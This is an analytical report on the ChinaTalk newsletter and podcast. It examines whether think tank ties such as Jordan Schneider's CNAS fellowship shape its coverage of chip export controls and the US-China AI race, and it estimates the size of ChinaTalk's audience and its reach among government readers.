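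Other ChinaTalk episodes fill some of the gap. In October 2022, days after the first big set of chip controls, the guest on *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* was a lawyer who represented many of the affected companies. A year later, for *New Export Controls!*, Schneider talked to three chip industry analysts and no think tank staff. His 2023 funding proposal mentions a roundtable on how Beijing saw the controls. The show featured Bill Reinsch's doubts about the controls through its CSIS partnership, so in that case a think tank tie brought in a sceptical view.

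When ChinaTalk itself has criticised the controls, it has often called them weak or badly designed. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, from December 2024, compared the Biden administration's approach to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, which gives China time to replace each one.

On the H200 episode, Schneider invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to make his case on the show, and later extended the offer to the White House. There is no sign that anyone accepted. Nvidia's absence may therefore be its own choice, but Castro or someone from ITIF could have argued for sales in its place. That month another China podcast, Sinica, discussed the decision with Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy work at the business consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge Group (Kuo 2025, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*).

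Biden's National Security Council is arguably the institution that stands out most in ChinaTalk's November coverage. Peter Harrell, who ran international economics there, appeared a week before McGuire and Gewirtz, in an episode that discussed why a Democratic Congress might write tougher chip controls into law. McGuire was also the guest on an emergency episode in June. People who helped run a policy know it well but are less likely than most to ask whether it was a mistake. None of the three appeared as a CNAS affiliate.

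### Helen Toner and Sebastian Mallaby on the race

Schneider states his views on the AI race most clearly when a guest or host doesn't share them. In late 2025 he interviewed Helen Toner, who had just become interim head of CSET, for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. He said he had thought for years that the race was inevitable, and that in many ways it had already happened, because the United States and China now have separate chips, models and cloud companies. He recalled people asking him whether talking about a race would speed it up, and his answer was "Bro, come on."

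Toner agreed with part of this. Around 2017 she was telling AI researchers that the US security establishment was already turning towards competition with China, whatever they thought about AI. But she said that American AI companies now use the rivalry to justify "everything from faster data center permits to avoiding AI regulation". She had long expected China's demographic and economic problems to ease the rivalry, perhaps in the 2030s, and she thought Trump's lack of focus on China might make a lasting disengagement more likely.

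Schneider himself had asked whether the rivalry could survive a president who wasn't interested in it. He thought it probably could, because American companies would want protection from Chinese competitors at home. He didn't take up Toner's point about avoiding regulation, which is the strongest reason to worry about how ChinaTalk frames AI. If companies benefit from talk of a race, a show that treats the race as a given may unintentionally help them.

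He had a similar disagreement with Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted him on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in July 2026. Mallaby wanted a deal with China soon on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because he feared that criminals or terrorists would use them. Schneider advised patience. He put a 30% chance on AI developers learning to prevent dangerous accidents in time. In the other 70% of cases, he expected Beijing to get frightened and act, after which a deal would be much easier. Over ten to twenty years, he preferred futures in which America has more computing power "to just do whatever it wants".

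In both conversations, the person from the think tank was more doubtful about racing than Schneider was. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such institutions are making him more hawkish. However, neither Toner nor Mallaby works at CNAS, and no comparable argument between Schneider and someone from CNAS is on record.

### Foreign students

Schneider's article "Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Students Is a Gift to China", which CNAS lists on his profile, opposes a restriction that the Trump administration aimed partly at Chinese students. Its title makes the case for openness in terms of the US rivalry with China, so the article isn't necessarily a break with the security establishment.

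He seems to have argued along the same lines in an interview that April. TBPN Digest's *ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider* (2025) reports that he cited Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born scientist whom America drove out in the 1950s and who later built weapons for Beijing. The digest is unreliable on details (it refers to a nonexistent Biden ban on the H20), so it is only a rough guide to what he said.

CNAS takes no institutional positions, so Schneider had none to depart from. His approach matches the way CNAS presents technology. *Sharper*, a CNAS roundup from November 2025, introduces its subject as how competition between the United States and China "manifests in the tech domain". The student article is therefore weak evidence of independence from CNAS, but it shows that Schneider's concern with competition doesn't always lead him to favour restrictions.

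### Other explanations

Schneider may have held these views before any think tank gave him a title. He told Toner that he had spent years before CSET existed trying to persuade funders that competition with China mattered. CSET opened in 2019 and the earliest evidence of his CNAS fellowship is from 2021, so if he remembers correctly, the view came first. This is his own account, given years later. The ChinaTalk episodes on chip controls discussed here all date from after he joined CNAS, so they can't show whether he held these views earlier.

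Schneider's 2023 proposal on Manifund put somewhat more emphasis on cooperation. In it, ChinaTalk warned that Beijing would train the Communist Party's values into its AI models, but also promised to help with "mutual understanding and international cooperation". In 2026 Schneider told Mallaby not to hurry a deal. He may have changed his mind, or he may have stressed cooperation in 2023 because he was asking AI safety donors for money. He has changed his mind on one point, since he said on the H20 episode that he "used to be more sanguine" about the Chinese state using private companies' technology.

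Joel Becker, one of the Manifund grantmakers, concluded at the time that Schneider was pushing for a more transparent information environment, "not for racing". Becker, a long-time listener, based this on a call with Schneider and the opinions of two people he trusted. He later wrote that he had become "more bearish" but still broadly stood by his assessment. His point about transparency has held up well, because ChinaTalk published its estimate of China's computing power with the code behind it and asked the government to collect better data. His claim that Schneider wasn't pushing for racing now needs qualifying. Schneider doesn't call for reckless development, and he told Mallaby that AI models had become dangerous enough that someone had to control them. But he wants America to keep a large lead, and he supports policies meant to slow China down.

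Like-minded people also seek each other out. CNAS was unlikely to give a title to someone uninterested in its subject, and Schneider invites people whose work he already admires. This explains most of the overlap without either side having influenced the other.

Money could matter more than the fellowship, which may be unpaid. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, funded CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, but its grant to ChinaTalk came only after Schneider had spent much of 2025 arguing against chip sales. Anthropic's grant is harder to rule out as an influence. Miller said on the H20 episode that Anthropic had been "pretty vocal" in opposing the sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. The grant is undated, so outsiders can't tell whether ChinaTalk was taking Anthropic's money while arguing for a policy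 Anthropic wanted.

Readers may influence ChinaTalk's coverage in the same direction as its think tank ties do. It writes for policymakers, who can change export controls but can do much less about, say, how Chinese companies treat their engineers. In the comments on ChinaTalk, some readers have objected to its position. One wrote that selling chips to China is good because it brings money to American companies. Another complained that the site had gone easy on Trump while he was "advantaging the enemy".

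The news probably shapes much of the coverage too. ChinaTalk makes its emergency episodes when Washington does something dramatic, and in 2025 and 2026 that was often a decision about chips.

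## How much of ChinaTalk's reach comes from think tanks?

Think tanks probably account for a small part of ChinaTalk's reach, at least in recent years. Its subscriber list has nearly tripled since 2023, and the visible think tank channels either look minor or mostly helped the think tank reach ChinaTalk's audience. This judgement rests on indirect signs, though. Nearly all the figures come from ChinaTalk itself, and none of them shows how people first came across it.

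### How big is the audience?

The newest figure is from mid-2026, when ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* announced that the newsletter had "just surpassed 75k subscribers on Substack".

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Where ChinaTalk gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | 26,000 | Manifund proposal |
| Around the start of 2025 | 50,000 | Post on its plans |
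| End of 2025 | 65,000 | Year-end review |
| Mid-2026 | 75,000 | List of 20 ideas |

In the 2023 proposal, ChinaTalk also claimed an "audience of over 35,000", which may include people who read without subscribing. It reported 300,000 newsletter reads a month, or about 35,000 per issue at two issues a week. That is more than one read per subscriber, so the count must include repeat visits, forwarded copies or website visitors.

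The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. ChinaTalk said at the end of the year that its list had grown 60% to 65,000, so it must have started at about 41,000. But it had earlier announced 50,000, and growth from there would be only 30%. Sidestack, a directory of Substack newsletters, lists more than 39,000 free subscribers for ChinaTalk. That makes a figure near 41,000 believable, but the count is undated, so it doesn't show when ChinaTalk reached that size.

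The most likely explanation is that the 50,000 post, which is also undated, came some weeks or months into 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, and the sudden interest in Chinese AI could have brought in thousands of readers. ChinaTalk may also have measured the 60% from a date before January.

The podcast figures are more consistent. ChinaTalk put out a hundred shows in 2025 and reported 10,000 to 15,000 listens for each, or 1 to 1.5 million in total. It also reported a million downloads. The two totals are only roughly comparable, because the listens include YouTube and the downloads presumably don't. According to Podnews, a site about the podcast industry, ChinaTalk's hosting service, Megaphone, is certified under the IAB standard, the advertising industry's rules for counting downloads. Its counting method is therefore respectable, but Podnews gives no numbers to check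 against ChinaTalk's.

Schneider's CNAS fellowship, which he had by February 2021, may have helped ChinaTalk grow throughout, but it can't explain why growth sped up. In the 2023 proposal, ChinaTalk claimed its audience had grown 140% over the previous year. If that refers to subscribers, the list had only about 11,000 in mid-2022, more than a year after he became a fellow. Most of the growth came later, when he was working on ChinaTalk full time, hiring staff and covering a subject that was suddenly in the news.

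### Is ChinaTalk bigger than a think tank?

In the year-end review, Schneider wrote that the next largest think tank newsletter on Substack, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology competition, had 35,000 subscribers. Citing their annual reports, he also wrote that CFR, the Atlantic Council and Brookings each had around 200,000 email subscribers in total. ChinaTalk had about a third as many as each of them, on a much smaller budget.

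These mailing list totals can't be compared directly. ChinaTalk's total covers one newsletter, while the think tanks' totals presumably cover every list they run, including those for people who follow the Middle East and never read about chips. ChinaTalk's list may well be the largest of the four among people interested in Chinese AI, but the totals don't show whether it is.

Substack also inflates subscriber lists. Its writers recommend other newsletters to new subscribers, who can add them with a click, and some of ChinaTalk's subscribers may have joined that way. The big think tanks built their lists elsewhere over two decades and hardly use Substack, so ChinaTalk had little competition from them in becoming the largest there.

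Subscriber totals also don't measure how many people read ChinaTalk. Views are a better indication, and Schneider wrote that even its worst posts get more than 10,000. If all those views came from subscribers, they would equal at least 15% of a list of 65,000.

Schneider claimed that CFR, with *The President's Inbox*, is the only foreign policy think tank with a bigger podcast than ChinaTalk, but he gave no figures. A directory listing puts the show's downloads at more than four million. Lindsay's *The President's Inbox Episodes by Topic (2024-2026)* puts the number of episodes since November 2016 at almost 500. That is roughly 8,000 downloads an episode, which is below ChinaTalk's range. But this nine-year average includes early episodes, when the audience was probably smaller, and ChinaTalk's figure includes YouTube, so either podcast could be the bigger one.

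### Lawfare's copies of the podcast

Lawfare, a publication and not a think tank, is the clearest case of another institution distributing ChinaTalk to its own audience. Its archive of ChinaTalk episodes runs to at least six pages of about a dozen each, so it has carried around seventy or more. There are no public figures for how many people listened there or how many of them went on to subscribe.

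Lawfare may also have stopped posting ChinaTalk episodes. In June 2026, the newest one on its page was the interview with Dan Wang, from around the end of summer 2025. ChinaTalk's own podcast feed had 25 newer episodes by early January 2026. If so, ChinaTalk gained its next 10,000 newsletter subscribers without that help.

CNAS probably had little to do with the arrangement. Lawfare's note on Schneider names ChinaTalk and three former employers but doesn't mention CNAS.

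### The CNAS title in the press

Schneider appeared on a New York Times podcast at the end of January 2025 and on CNBC a month later. CNAS's listing for the podcast, *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), and its post about the CNBC appearance both give his connection to ChinaTalk and his CNAS title.

These posts show that he reached large audiences while holding the title, but not that the title got him invited or that the presenters mentioned it. DeepSeek is a simpler explanation for the New York Times invitation, which came less than two weeks after the company released R1. Producers needed someone who could explain a Chinese AI company, and by ChinaTalk's own estimate "maybe three people" were writing full time in English about the industry. A think tank title might still have reassured a producer who had never heard of ChinaTalk.

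By the end of that year, he could evidently get invitations without it. *Ep 78* (2025) of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast about AI, bills him as "Host of China Talk" and gives no think tank affiliation.

### Appearances with CFR

Schneider's best-documented appearance on a think tank's own show is his July 2026 conversation with Sebastian Mallaby on *The Spillover*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. According to the council's transcript, Mallaby introduced him as the founder of ChinaTalk and joked that he was "an overnight success after 10 years of hard slog". Mallaby also called himself a beginner at podcasting and congratulated Schneider on his many fans.

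Some CFR listeners presumably discovered ChinaTalk that day. But ChinaTalk also released the episode to its own audience, so CFR's podcast got publicity from the more experienced host.

An earlier link with CFR also brought a think tank to ChinaTalk's audience, rather than putting Schneider on a CFR programme. *Détente 2.0 with Mike Froman of CFR* (15 December 2025) was the CFR president's first appearance on ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk's *CFR's Mike Froman on Détente 2.0 and Running a Think Tank* introduces Froman as "a substacker" as well as CFR's president, and previews a discussion of think tank salaries and funding.

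CFR's main podcast, *The President's Inbox*, wasn't introducing its listeners to Schneider, who isn't among the guests in Lindsay's list of episodes from 2024 to January 2026. The list does include Chris McGuire, Rush Doshi and Dmitri Alperovitch, who were all on ChinaTalk in 2025.

### Do think tank guests bring readers?

Think tanks could expand ChinaTalk's reach by sharing episodes with their followers. ChinaTalk hasn't published downloads for individual episodes, so outsiders can't tell whether a guest from Brookings draws more listeners than a historian does.

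ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* lists Jon Czin of Brookings and Kevin Xu as regulars on the show. Xu, an investor rather than a think tank analyst, is the more obvious source of new subscribers because he has his own newsletter, *Interconnected*.

Of the 25 episodes on ChinaTalk's feed in early January 2026, only three have titles naming someone who worked mainly at a think tank: Froman, Helen Toner and Alperovitch. Another twelve belong to recurring series, such as the defence series *Second Breakfast*, whose titles name no guests. Some of the regular speakers may work at think tanks, so three is a minimum.

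Most of the successes ChinaTalk has written about seem to have little to do with think tanks. It called the response to its travel writing "exceptional" and implied that an interview with the military strategist Edward Luttwak had gone viral. Czin's account of the purges in China's military comes first in its list of 20 ideas from early 2026, but most of the others come from articles by staff and contributors.

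Think tank staff also benefit from appearing on ChinaTalk, which gives them a ready-made audience for technology and China policy. When Toner had just taken over at CSET, Schneider interviewed her for about an hour and asked about her vision for the organisation. CSET could have published that on its own site, but ChinaTalk already had the audience. The CSIS series gave CSIS's experts the same opportunity.

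### Do institutional names still matter?

Schneider thinks that brands matter in Washington "way less than they used to". In the 2025 review he wrote that a smart newsletter can in some ways earn more credibility than a job at a famous think tank, university or news organisation. As evidence, he cited the writer Jasmine Sun's report that a senior Washington Post reporter considered anything over 10,000 views good. But views measure audience size, not credibility, and a newspaper may count them differently from Substack.

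The introductions on *The Spillover* and *Unsupervised Learning* support him, since both hosts thought ChinaTalk was enough of a credential. But ChinaTalk was already well known by then. A CNAS title probably helped more in 2021, when Schneider had a much smaller audience and was asking senior people for an hour of their time. He also chose to mention it on an older version of ChinaTalk's About page. The title may have helped ChinaTalk get started, even if it now adds little, but there is too little public evidence from those years to test this.

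### Readers in government

Who reads ChinaTalk may matter more than how many people do. On the same About page, Schneider claimed that "thousands of senior government officials and business leaders" rely on ChinaTalk, and that its readers "quite literally write the policies" on China. He named White House leaders and senior congressional staff among them, and said half the podcast's listeners were abroad.

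These claims appear under the heading "Advertise on ChinaTalk!" and are best read as advertising copy. The copy gives no breakdown of the list and doesn't define "senior". It more specifically claims more than a hundred active subscribers at the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. ChinaTalk could estimate that number from email addresses, but outsiders can't check it.

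The page also has endorsements from named people, which are better evidence. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, is quoted as saying "I like it", and H.R. McMaster, who held the job under Trump, calls the podcast his "go-to Peloton listen". Chris Buckley of the New York Times credits ChinaTalk with explaining something to him that nobody else had. These quotes suggest that some very senior people have listened, but ChinaTalk picked them, and three or four admirers are little evidence of what thousands of officials listen to.

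Independent evidence is scarce. Web searches turn up no citation of ChinaTalk in a congressional hearing or official report, but they can easily miss a footnote in a long document, and officials don't usually cite the newsletters that shaped their thinking. In 2023 Schneider offered potential funders a private list of officials he had briefed, which would be stronger evidence of access if it were public.

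The guest list offers a partial check. ChinaTalk's podcast has interviewed Senator Mark Warner about the RESTRICT Act, a bill on technology from foreign adversaries. In early 2026, two members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission discussed its annual report to Congress on the podcast, as ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* describes. Politicians and commissioners have many ways to get attention, so these guests must have thought ChinaTalk's audience was worth an hour, whether or not they read the newsletter. One of the commissioners, Mike Kuiken, works at the Hoover Institution, a think tank, but ChinaTalk had him on to talk about the commission's work.
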